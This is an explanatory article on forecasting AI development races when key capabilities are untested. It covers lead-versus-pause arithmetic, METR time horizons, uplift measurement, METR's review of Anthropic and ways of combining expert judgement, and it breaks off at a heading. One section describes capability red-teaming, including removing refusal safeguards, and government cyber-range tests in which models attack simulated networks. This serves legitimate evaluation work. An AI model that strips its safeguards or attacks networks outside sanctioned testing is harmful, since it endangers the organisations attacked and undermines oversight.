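# Forecasting AI Development Races and Deployment When Key Capabilities Are Untested

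## What is being forecast, and why untested capabilities make it hard

An AI development race is a contest between AI companies, and between the states behind them, in which competitors value being first or ahead so much that they may give up safety for speed. Forecasting one means estimating who will build which system and when, who will deploy it, and with what result. This is hard mainly because the capabilities that matter most to the result are untested. Some do not exist yet, developers keep others secret, and some are hard to test under realistic conditions.

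Suppose one AI developer is four months ahead of its rival. It has just trained a new model and must decide whether its researchers should use it to build the next one. This is internal deployment, which doesn't require a public release. If the model is good at research, using it immediately could extend the lead, but any undiscovered flaw may carry over to its successor. Testing the model for research ability and flaws takes time, and the rival will soon face the same choice about its own model while only guessing what the leader already has.

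Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, faced a version of this choice in November 2026. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* reports that chief executive Dario Amodei announced the company would wait 14 days before using any new frontier model (one at the leading edge of capability) to improve later ones, though he recommended 60 to 90 days. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* recounts that Amodei wrote in October that holding back the company's Mythos model from February to June had probably lost it "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

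### The forecasting chain

A forecast about the two developers has five linked parts: capability, lead, decision, deployment and outcome. The forecaster estimates what the new model can do and how far ahead that puts its owner, then predicts what each company and government will choose, given its beliefs about the model's capability and the owner's lead. Those choices determine whether the model is used inside the company or outside it, and the outcome follows from that deployment. Where the model is used matters because many rules apply only at release. Scripps News reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Amodei has called for risk assessments that also cover models used internally.

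An error in the first link spreads to all the others and can grow as it does. Suppose the new model makes research go *s* times as fast, and the rival gets no such help until it has an equal model four months later. If the front-runner uses its model at once, it will be 4*s* months ahead when the rival gets its own, counted in months of progress at the old pace. If it waits two months first, it will be 2 + 2*s* months ahead. The wait shortens its lead by 2(*s* − 1) months of progress.

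| Speed-up (*s*) | Lead if used at once | Lead after a two-month wait | Cost of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 4.4 months | 4.2 months | 0.2 months |
| 2 | 8 months | 6 months | 2 months |
| 3 | 12 months | 8 months | 4 months |

A forecaster who estimates the speed-up at 1.1 when it is really 2 is off by a factor of less than two, but underestimates the lead lost by waiting by a factor of ten. Suppose the front-runner will accept losing at most one month of lead. It waits if the speed-up is 1.1 but not if it is 2, so a modest error about capability reverses the predicted decision. That decision may also affect whether anyone tests the model before using it and whether the rival hurries. The companies act on what they believe about the speed-up, so the forecaster has to estimate their beliefs as well as the speed-up itself.

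Something like this happened to the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit forecasting group best known for the scenario AI 2027. On its middle settings, the group's April 2025 model forecast a superhuman coder in January 2027 or September 2028, depending on the assumed shape of the trend. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a rebuilt version published that December, moved the forecast to December 2031. About two of the five years between the earliest date and the new one came from a lower estimate of how much AI speeds up AI research before it fully automates coding. The old model's builders had assumed, without realising it, that software improvements do not get harder to find. They wrote that better modelling had changed their views more than new evidence had. The evidence then changed as well, and by November 2026 the group's director, Daniel Kokotajlo, was again expecting an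 "intelligence explosion" in 2027, as Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reported. Anyone who had tied a decision to those dates would have had to reverse it twice in under two years.

### Four kinds of untested capability

Forecasters often say they need better tests. How much a test would help depends on why the capability is untested.

Some capabilities do not exist yet. Nobody can examine an AI that does all of AI research by itself, so forecasters extrapolate from weaker systems to conditions that no one has observed. Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* says that some function turns AI talent and computing power into progress, but nobody knows how it behaves when there is far more talent than computing power. Progress could fizzle out or "go vertical". Tests on today's models can narrow the starting point of the extrapolation,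 but they cannot show how a system that no one has built would behave.

Other capabilities exist but are secret. In autumn 2026, four researchers from METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic. They concluded that AI development there, judged by scores on well-specified tests, was going very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of help from AI models. Mother Jones reported that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, saying it could help competitors. Experts disagreed about how much the published remainder showed. More testing would do little here, since people inside the company have already seen the results. Disclosure would help, as would an auditor whose right of access does not depend on the company's goodwill. Either would also help outsiders check a developer's decisions. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside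 Anthropic saw the original start date of its postponed training run or will see the new one.

A third group of capabilities has been tested, but only in artificial conditions. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the American research organisation RAND, cites a randomised trial by METR in which experienced programmers worked 19 percent slower with early-2025 AI tools while believing that the tools had made them 20 percent faster. Those tools are long out of date, so the result is not evidence about current ones, but it shows how much users' impressions can differ from measured results. Output counts can also mislead. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025, but progress need not have increased in proportion.

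More testing helps most here, provided that it uses longer tasks, real projects and proper comparison groups, but cost is the obstacle. In the AI Futures Project's December 2025 update, Kokotajlo noted that building tasks and timing humans on them gets exponentially more expensive as the tasks get longer, and he worried that METR might give up the measurement by 2027.

Finally, the effect of some capabilities depends on how others respond. A model that finds flaws in software gives an attacker an advantage only until defenders repair those flaws. A test can measure how many flaws the model finds, but not how quickly thousands of organisations will repair them, and publishing the result may speed up the repairs. Researchers use role-played exercises to study such responses. Forecasts can provoke responses too. Sarma and colleagues give the example of Moore's law, the observation that the number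 of components on a chip doubles at a regular pace. The chip industry adopted it as a shared roadmap, which helped make the prediction come true.

One capability can pass through several of these conditions. An automated AI researcher that does not exist today may be a company secret next year, and its effect on the race will still depend on how the rival responds.

### Milestones and stages

"Artificial general intelligence" (AGI), the usual name for AI with broadly human-level ability, has too many definitions to be a clear target. Forecasters of AI races therefore often use narrower milestones. Three come up repeatedly, and the AI Futures Project has defined each precisely for its model.

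An Automated Coder (AC) is an AI good enough at coding that a leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In the model, the threshold is the point at which a present-day project would go as fast with an AC and no human coders as with its human coders and no AI. The AC is allowed to use 5 percent of the project's computing power.

A Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) can fully automate AI research and has research taste equal to the best human's. Research taste is the judgement used to choose directions, select experiments and learn from the results. A SAR must also qualify as an AC. Using 1 percent of the company's computing power, it must match the research taste of a project whose researchers are all as skilled as its best one.

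A Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) equals or beats the best human experts at nearly every kind of cognitive work. Under the exact definition, if the system were placed in the present day with the resources of a large technology company and three months to prepare, it could automate 95 percent of the remote-work jobs in the United States. It only has to handle a tenth of those jobs at once, but it must be able to do so for any tenth, using half of the country's AI-relevant computing power.

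The precision makes models easier to compare, but the milestones are still hard to observe. No company will dismiss all its programmers to find out whether it has an AC, so forecasters will have to infer from indirect signs that someone has crossed a threshold, probably after the fact. The milestones have become standard anyway. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger thezvi, responding to METR's report, put the chance of a SAR in 2027 below 50 percent, "but not so far under".

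All three milestones describe what a system can do, whether or not anyone uses it. Sarma and colleagues distinguish three stages that people often confuse. Capability existence begins when a system first has the ability, probably inside the company that made it. Operational deployment begins when the ability is part of widely used products or workflows. Societal transformation begins when it measurably affects productivity, jobs, national security or relations between states. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 can both be right.

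The gaps between the stages are hard to forecast. American factories took two to four decades to turn electrification into productivity gains across manufacturing, but ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months. In a race, internal deployment can affect the lead well before the second stage. A front-runner that uses a model only for its own research may extend its lead without any sign of it in product launches or economic statistics.

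### Deep uncertainty

An insurer can price the risk of a house fire because past fires show how often they happen. AI races involve deep uncertainty, which means that people cannot agree on the model that describes the process or on the probabilities to put into it. Sarma and colleagues found that different definitions explain only part of the disagreement, and that people with similar training, in the same organisations and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions.

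METR's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that an AI can complete at a stated success rate. It has grown quickly for years. In December 2025, Kokotajlo used the AI Futures Project's model with his own settings to forecast when an automated coder (AC) would arrive. The model gave about 2029 if the growth was faster than exponential and 2034 if it was exponential. The exponential version gave 2030 when it used the faster doubling time of recent models, about four months. The measurements available then did not show which curve was right. Averaging 2029 and 2034 gives a year that neither curve predicts, and it hides the disagreement that a planner most needs to know about.

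A track record would usually help, but the field has little of one. Sarma and colleagues conclude that forecasting infrastructure is immature. It lacks AGI forecasts that have come due, benchmarks that resist saturation and gaming, continuous tracking of what models can do, and independent checks on the most influential models. Success on short, well-defined questions may not carry over to an event without precedent. Sarma and colleagues rate trends in computing power and investment as robust, along with the general movement of forecasts towards earlier dates, but they rate predictions of a specific year as poor. Language models drafted most of their review, and the human researchers directed, checked and revised it.

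### Forecasts, scenarios, simulations and plans

Four kinds of work on the future of AI look alike because they all contain dates and describe events that have not happened.

A forecast states how likely an event is, or when it will happen, in a form that someone can later score. Astral Codex Ten, for example, gives a 25 percent chance by 2027, 50 percent by 2034 and 75 percent by 2045 of AI intelligent enough to do 90 percent of knowledge-work jobs. A scenario is a connected account of one way events could go, and it may not include a probability. An exploratory simulation lets events play out under set rules to see what can happen. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 sessions of one such game. If most sessions ended in conflict, that would be a reason to study how conflicts start, but it would not show that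 conflict is likely in the real world, because the designers chose the rules and the players were not heads of government.

A plan sets out what people should do. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that in July 2026 the AI Futures Project proposed delaying superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond the best humans, until 2040. Its plan would do this through slower research, more openness from AI companies and a wider spread of power among companies and countries. Whether governments will agree to this is a question for forecasting, separate from whether the delay would help if they did. The same group has now published a scenario named after 2027, a model that pointed to the early 2030s and a plan for 2040, and a reader who takes all three as forecasts will think the group contradicts itself.

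The scenario tradition is much older than the AI race. Gruetzemacher and colleagues trace it to at least the 1960s, when Herman Kahn pioneered scenario analysis at RAND. The oil company Shell later adopted an approach derived from Kahn's work, came through the 1973 oil crisis better than others in its industry, and made the technique popular in business. Wargames developed separately as a way to train officers and explore possible conflicts, and by the 1960s analysts were using them to study nuclear catastrophe. Scenario planners in this tradition prepare for plausible events, whether or not they are likely.

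RAND gives similar advice on AGI. Sarma and colleagues recommend using forecasts to structure scenarios, and they warn against optimising around a single date. They want governments to prepare for early AGI the way defence planners prepare for a crisis over Taiwan, without first agreeing on its probability. They also want forecasters to ask conditional questions, because a decision-maker cannot tell from a bare probability what difference any action would make. For the two developers, asking what happens to the lead if the front-runner waits two months is more useful than asking when a SAR will arrive.

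The review's advice has limits, some of which it acknowledges. Under the shortest timelines, most of the preparations it proposes would come too late. There are also more plausible scenarios than any government can prepare for, so choosing among them still requires rough judgements of likelihood. And although the review covers capability and deployment at length, it leaves out comparisons of national capabilities and strategies, so it says little about who is ahead or what the side that is behind will do.

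## Estimating capabilities that have not been tested

To judge who is ahead in an AI race, a forecaster needs to estimate what each side's systems can do, and tests supply only part of that estimate. Forecasters fill in the rest by extending a trend in past results, measuring a proxy (something that tends to move with the untested ability), or setting lower and upper bounds. Published estimates often combine these methods. A forecaster might convert a benchmark score into a time horizon and then extend the horizon along a trend.

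### Extending a trend

Forecasters of AI research most often extend METR's time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the task length at which a model should succeed 50 or 80 percent of the time, based on over a hundred software tasks. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains the calculation. METR runs each model about eight times on every task, times people on the same tasks, and fits a logistic curve, which is S-shaped and converts the length of a task into a probability of success:

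P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*a* − *b* log₂ *t*))

Here *t* is the time a person needs, *a* reflects the model's general strength, and *b* is how steeply success falls each time the task doubles in length. The 50 percent horizon is the *t* that makes the exponent zero, or 2^(*a*/*b*). For 80 percent, *a* − *b* log₂ *t* must equal 1.39, so the 80 percent horizon is the 50 percent horizon divided by 2^(1.39/*b*). If *b* is 0.7, the 80 percent horizon is about a quarter of the 50 percent one.

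METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure, when OpenAI's o3 had a 50 percent horizon of about 110 minutes. According to METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), the horizon had doubled every seven months since 2019, and possibly every four months in 2024.

To extend the trend, a forecaster counts the doublings between today's horizon and the target, log₂(target ÷ current), and multiplies by the doubling time. Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* puts Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, at roughly 16 hours. From there the arithmetic gives these dates:

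| Target | Doublings needed | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month of work (160 hours) | 3.3 | May 2027 | December 2027 |
| One year of work (2,000 hours) | 7.0 | August 2028 | October 2029 |

The slower rate adds two months for every doubling, so the two forecasts are seven months apart for the nearer target and fourteen for the farther one.

The starting point is uncertain too. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, released two months before Mythos Preview, was 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) explains that METR needs some tasks a model can solve and some it can't. Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, which left little basis for an upper bound. The interval spans 3.7 doublings, or about 15 months of progress at the four-month rate.

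The slope of the time horizon trend seems more reliable than its level. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis with the uncertainty in the human times included. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation. The horizons were less stable, because a systematic error as large as the usual difference between testers would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3. That is 1.2 doublings, which would shift the dates in the table by five months at the faster rate and seven at the slower. The slope could still be biased if METR timed stronger programmers on the harder tasks, which would make the long tasks look shorter than they are. ErnestScribbler did not have the data to check this.

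When forecasters have no direct test of a capability, they estimate it from proxies such as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* converted the jump in ECI between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview into 2.86 doublings and predicted a horizon of 87 hours, more than five times METR's figure. Starting from 87 hours gives an earlier date for the year-long task, October 2027 at the faster rate. Ramez Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs* cites a later estimate by Benjamin Todd, founder of the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours. Todd used Anthropic's own version of the index and put the most powerful available models at 30 to 40 hours. The two conversions used closely related indices but gave a lower figure for newer models than for an older one, which suggests that the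 conversion can be off by a factor of two or more.

Even a perfect horizon forecast would leave open how long a horizon an automated coder (AC) needs, a parameter that forecasters dispute.

### The elicitation gap and red-teaming

Testers decide which instructions and tools a model gets, how many attempts it gets and how much computing power it can use. The elicitation gap is the difference between what a model did under their setup and what it could do under the best setup.

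Because of this gap, a forecaster learns more from a success than from a failure. One verified success proves that the model can do the task, while a failure may only mean that the testers missed the right setup. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a model can break into a certain kind of network, and a 60 percent chance that the testers will bring out the ability if the model has it. After a failed test, the probability that the model has the ability falls only to 29 percent. If the testers had a 95 percent chance of bringing it out, the probability would fall to 5 percent. A report that a model "could not" do something is therefore difficult to use without details of how hard the testers tried. Repeating the same test helps only to a limited extent, because a model that succeeds on one attempt in five will still fail twelve in a row about 7 percent of the time,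 and any flaw in the setup affects all twelve attempts.

Capability red-teaming is a deliberate search for a setup in which a model performs better. Red-teamers, who may be people or other AI systems, rewrite the instructions, add tools, allow more time and attempts, train the model further on the task, or remove the safeguards that make it refuse. Each success raises the lower bound on what the model can do. If a skilled and well-funded team keeps failing, a low estimate becomes more believable, but this does not establish an upper bound, because someone may find a better method later.

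In 2026, AI models took months to demonstrate a capability that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, had expected to remain out of reach. AISI tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks that the models attack. In April, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a small and weakly defended range. AISI then built harder ranges in consultation with the National Cyber Security Centre. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that the model solved Zero Energy, which had taken five months to build, and that AISI had predicted no model released in 2026 would solve it.

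On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) announced that two OpenAI models had solved the cybersecurity simulation Zero Energy. According to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, at a median cost of $168, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, at $429. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. A forecaster who had only Sol's success rate of zero could not have told from it how close success was. Tests that record how far a model got give more warning than tests that record only whether it passed.

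AISI ran the models with their cyber safeguards off, and a setup error gave them more initial access to internal systems than it had intended, though no login credentials. The runs therefore show what the models can do once inside a network. AISI has not yet tested on this range whether they can get in from outside or evade a security team that is watching. It plans to test starting positions both inside and outside the network in the next version. Even so, Engadget notes that AISI treats the result as a minimum and thinks the models can probably do more.

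### Measuring uplift

The ability that matters most in a race is speeding up AI research, which is usually measured by uplift, or how much faster people work with AI than without it. The easiest way to estimate uplift is to ask the people using AI. In March 2026 Anthropic surveyed 130 employees, and The Decoder reports that the median answer was a fourfold increase in output with Mythos Preview. By autumn, users of Anthropic's most capable internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to informal polls and interviews described in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* A few months earlier, they had reported half that multiple with Claude Mythos 5.

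There are good reasons to discount these numbers. Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, explains in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* that a fourfold uplift, taken literally, means Anthropic would be as happy without AI if each technical employee could do four hours of work in every hour, including meetings and thinking. Redwood thought this very unlikely. METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report on automated research and found that its staff survey provided little evidence about risk, because the sample was small, the answer options were coarse and the questions were poorly framed. Anthropic also thinks the true figure is somewhat below four.

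Even an accurate measure of people's productivity would not give the speed of progress, because projects also include time that AI does not shorten. Suppose 45 percent of a project's time is spent on such things as waiting for experiments to finish. Making the rest 12 times as fast makes the whole project only about twice as fast, since 1 ÷ (0.45 + 0.55/12) is 2.0.

Experiments don't rely on self-report, but selection effects can make their results unreliable. METR tried to repeat its 2025 trial of programmers with newer tools, and Birchtree's *An update from the study that said devs were actually slower* quotes METR's conclusion that developers were probably faster with AI by early 2026. The data were "only very weak evidence" of how much faster, because the people or tasks in the experiment were no longer typical.

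METR responded by fixing the task and varying the model. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that randomly assigned participants to Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours of active work to make a training script run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. Because everyone can use AI, nobody has a reason to refuse the control group, but the design measures only the gain from one model to the next. The pilot also covers only one task, whose result can be measured by timing the script.

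Capabilities can also be measured in money. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes METR's "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an AI and a human buy the same improvement. The AI is cheaper only below that budget. METR tried this on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, where human contributors spend about $2,500 worth of labour on each 1 percent of speed-up. Six models, allowed up to $10,000 per run, had horizons between $0 and $3,300. The best, Opus 4.8, gained about 1.5 percent. These models are now behind the frontier, and METR considers the human cost very uncertain, but unlike a time horizon, the measure shows whether an AI keeps finding improvements after the cheap ones are gone.

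### METR's investigation inside Anthropic

The most direct attempt to measure AI's effect on AI research was METR's investigation between 12 August and 29 October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR put the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff on the work and held about 15 interviews. It also reports that METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use its models for free. According to the list thezvi quotes, METR's staff also saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, data on training and algorithmic efficiency, headcount, spending on AI agents, and internal surveys of uplift.

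METR estimated that AI progress in October 2026 was twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a multiple of 1.3 or 3. The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI. AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). That estimate includes three models that Anthropic finished training between July and October but had not released. According to thezvi, adding the recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9, so an outsider who tracked only public models would have seen less acceleration.

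The estimate depends on choices in the analysis. Bot Mutiny reports that other reasonable choices gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including models from every developer gave 1.4. METR offered two explanations for that lower number: Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. The acceleration would be smaller than it looks only if the first explanation is right.

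METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. If Anthropic is progressing twice as fast as before, AI supplies 0.8 of the extra 1.0, and without it Anthropic would be progressing about 1.2 times as fast as before. METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, but other causes are harder to exclude. Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano in which faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration, which leaves AI's share uncertain. METR also thinks causes other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025. The 80 percent figure is best read as the judgement of people who saw the data, and it is much less certain than the 1.9 figure.

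Outsiders cannot check that judgement. Anthropic could redact anything that was not already public, and METR could disclose only that it had done so and whether the findings depended on the redacted material. The findings did depend on it. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR wrote that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence it found most informative. The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. Its absence especially matters for METR's finding that it saw no sign of a bottleneck that would stop further progress within a year. METR's view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it learned more, and readers cannot see what changed it.

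Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that publishing exactly what drives the speed-up would give other developers a roadmap and increase the risks METR worries about. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. His argument has some force in a race, where a rival can use a good capability estimate as easily as a regulator can, but it does not rule out showing the full evidence to a second auditor. Bot Mutiny adds that Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between capabilities and safety, and that METR acknowledged it could lose access if it criticised redactions.

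Small differences in these estimates can have large consequences. In August, Anthropic said in a public document that AI had sped up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic called a factor above two plausible in the private version, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. No available method can distinguish 1.97 from 2. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Several forecasters moved their dates earlier after the November report.

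### Benchmark tasks and real research

METR measured the doubling on well-specified tasks that a program or a language model can grade. It warns that the acceleration may not extend to messier work, as Chan and Huamani note in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. Witkin had already criticised the time horizon on similar grounds in *Against the METR graph*, pointing out that the benchmark's tasks are scored automatically, involve no other agents, seldom require careful use of a limited resource and rarely punish a mistake. He concluded that the benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace knowledge workers. That goes too far, since success on long software tasks is some evidence, but the differences he lists all tend to make real work harder.

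METR tried to narrow the gap on 20 November with much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) concludes that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) summarises the results. Some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but the models did worse on tasks that call for judgement. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Such tasks call for something like the research taste that a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) would need, and they are expensive to test because experts have to grade the answers.

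Naam uses data from work inside AI companies to calculate that AI agents handle research tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, at an 80 percent success rate. Horizons predicted from the ECI are 41 and 33 times as long. Some of this gap was expected, because METR times skilled programmers who are new to a project, and an expert who knows the project can be up to ten times as fast. Even a tenfold difference would leave a factor of three or four unexplained.

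The gap's effect on a forecast depends on whether the gap is growing. If it stays at a factor of 33, AI performance on real work would trail the benchmark trend by about five doublings, or 20 months if horizons double every four months. Naam argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's 80 percent horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend predicts. If so, performance on real work is improving more slowly than performance on the benchmark, and a forecast that extends the benchmark trend will overstate it by more each year.

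OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, published in November, supports part of this. Between March and October, agents' estimated success without help rose from 23 to 46 percent on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent on tasks of four to eight hours. Those are large gains in seven months, from a low level. METR's logistic curve shows how they can coexist with Naam's slow growth. Placing each band at its geometric midpoint (2.8 and 5.7 hours) and fitting the curve to the two success rates for each month gives roughly:

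| Horizon on OpenAI's research tasks | March 2026 | October 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| At 50 percent success | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 2.6 times |
| At 80 percent success | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 1.3 times |

The 50 percent horizon doubled about every five months, close to the benchmark trend, while the 80 percent horizon barely changed. Two points per month are too few to test the fit, and the 80 percent figures lie far outside the range of the data, so the table is only a rough guide. It does suggest that Naam's conclusion depends heavily on the success rate he chose.

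We would expect a flatter curve if many of the remaining failures had little to do with task length. Some tasks that researchers give an agent are ambiguous, impossible as stated, or spoiled by a broken tool. If one task in five were like that, even a flawless model could not exceed an 80 percent success rate at any length. Naam adjusted OpenAI's figures for such cases and found that his conclusions hardly changed, but the size of the adjustment is uncertain. Researchers may also give better agents harder work, which would hide some of the improvement.

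Success also varied by the kind of work. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks involving monitoring training runs, 35 percent of those involving launching them, and 25 percent of those involving writing the code that serves models to users. A single horizon averages over these kinds of work, though the kind the agents do worst may limit how fast a project moves. Unreliable agents can still matter to the race, because people can check their work and try again. OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months, and the median answer was 30 percent of their team's computing power.

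## Eliciting and combining expert judgement

No test can show how far ahead a company will be when AI takes over its research, or how much of that lead it would give up for safety, so forecasters ask people who might know. Qubit's *Kánaán, világvége vagy totális diktatúra?* retells Kokotajlo's podcast account of a poll he took in 2026 at a talk to about a hundred people, about 40 percent of whom worked at frontier AI companies. He asked for a show of hands on how many months ahead of its rivals a company will be when it fully automates its AI research, and on how much of that lead it would voluntarily give up to develop more safely. The typical answer was a lead of about three months, of which the company would give up a third.

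Together those answers suggest a pause of one month. They are interesting because many of the voters work for companies that would have to make the choice, but a show of hands is a weak method. The sample was whoever came to the talk. People could see how others were voting, and some may have had colleagues or employers in mind. The public report relies on Kokotajlo's memory and gives no ranges or reasons.

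Multiplying two typical answers can also mislead. Suppose half the audience expected a one-month lead with none of it given up, and the other half expected a five-month lead with two-thirds given up. The average lead would be three months and the average share given up would be one-third, which multiply to a one-month pause. But the average expected pause would be 1.7 months, and half the audience would expect no pause at all.

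### How a structured elicitation runs

In a structured elicitation, the organisers fix the procedure before anyone answers, starting with whose judgement they need. For Kokotajlo's questions, they would need people who run AI research, people from several competing companies who have taken part in decisions about releasing models, officials who could intervene, and generalist forecasters with good track records. The organisers should also note who declines, since the people who know most may be bound by confidentiality.

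Next they write a question that a stranger could later resolve from the wording alone. "Fully automates its AI research" could become "has a superhuman AI researcher (SAR)". The lead could be measured as the number of months until a second company has one, and the pause as the number of days before the first company uses its SAR to build a successor. Someone with access to both companies would still have to establish the dates.

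Small details in a question's wording can decide how it resolves. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) describes a question about when the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. The median expert gave a 50 percent chance of this happening by 2030. On 12 June 2026, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The suspension did not count because it came after the models' initial release, so a forecaster who had expected this kind of intervention would get no credit for it.

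Each expert then gives quantiles instead of a single best guess. A 5 percent quantile of two weeks means the expert sees a 5 percent chance that the lead is shorter than two weeks. Organisers usually want the 5, 50 and 95 percent quantiles, and often ask for the outer two first so that experts do not start from a best guess and adjust too little. An expert who answers two weeks, three months and one year agrees with the typical voter at Kokotajlo's talk, but also tells a planner how likely a one-month pause is to lose the company its lead.

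The experts then read one another's estimates and reasons, usually without names, and revise their own in private. Sharing estimates helps when one expert knows something the others don't, but it does harm when experts move towards the average because disagreement is uncomfortable. Careful organisers therefore keep both the first and final estimates.

Finally, the organisers combine the answers and score them once they know the outcome. A common measure for yes-or-no questions is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and lower scores are better. A forecast of 80 percent scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't.

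Other forecasting methods also use expert judgement. Modellers use expert guesses to set parameters that nobody has measured, and researchers have questioned the facilitators of Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game about AI races, to learn from its sessions.

### Combining the answers

Suppose three experts estimate the probability that a developer with a lead of under three months will wait at least 30 days before using its SAR for research. They answer 1, 20 and 60 percent. Three common rules give three different results:

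| Rule | Calculation | Combined probability |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | (1 + 20 + 60) ÷ 3 | 27% |
| Median | Middle answer | 20% |
| Geometric mean of odds | Cube root of (1/99 × 1/4 × 3/2) = 0.156, then 0.156 ÷ 1.156 | 13% |

The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it won't happen, so a probability of 20 percent gives odds of 1/4. The geometric mean of odds gives extreme answers more influence than the arithmetic mean does. If the first expert said 0.1 percent instead of 1 percent, the arithmetic mean would barely change, while the geometric mean of odds would fall from 13 to 7 percent. If one expert answered zero, the geometric mean would be zero whatever the other two said.

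The arithmetic mean makes sense if one expert has the right view and nobody knows which one. The geometric mean suits experts who have weighed different pieces of evidence sensibly. If all three experts learn the same new fact and agree how strongly it bears on the question, the geometric mean gives the same result whether they update before or after their answers are combined. It also gives very small probabilities a lot of influence, which is justified when the expert has real inside knowledge but not when they just like to sound certain. When the answers are this far apart, a planner should see all three.

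In AI Impacts' large surveys of AI researchers, each respondent gave three pairs of years and probabilities. Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that analysts combine these forecasts by fitting a continuous distribution to each person's answers and then aggregating the distributions, and that both steps require judgement. When experts split between two dates, averaging their probabilities for each year preserves the split, but averaging the years hides it.

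### Surveys of AI researchers

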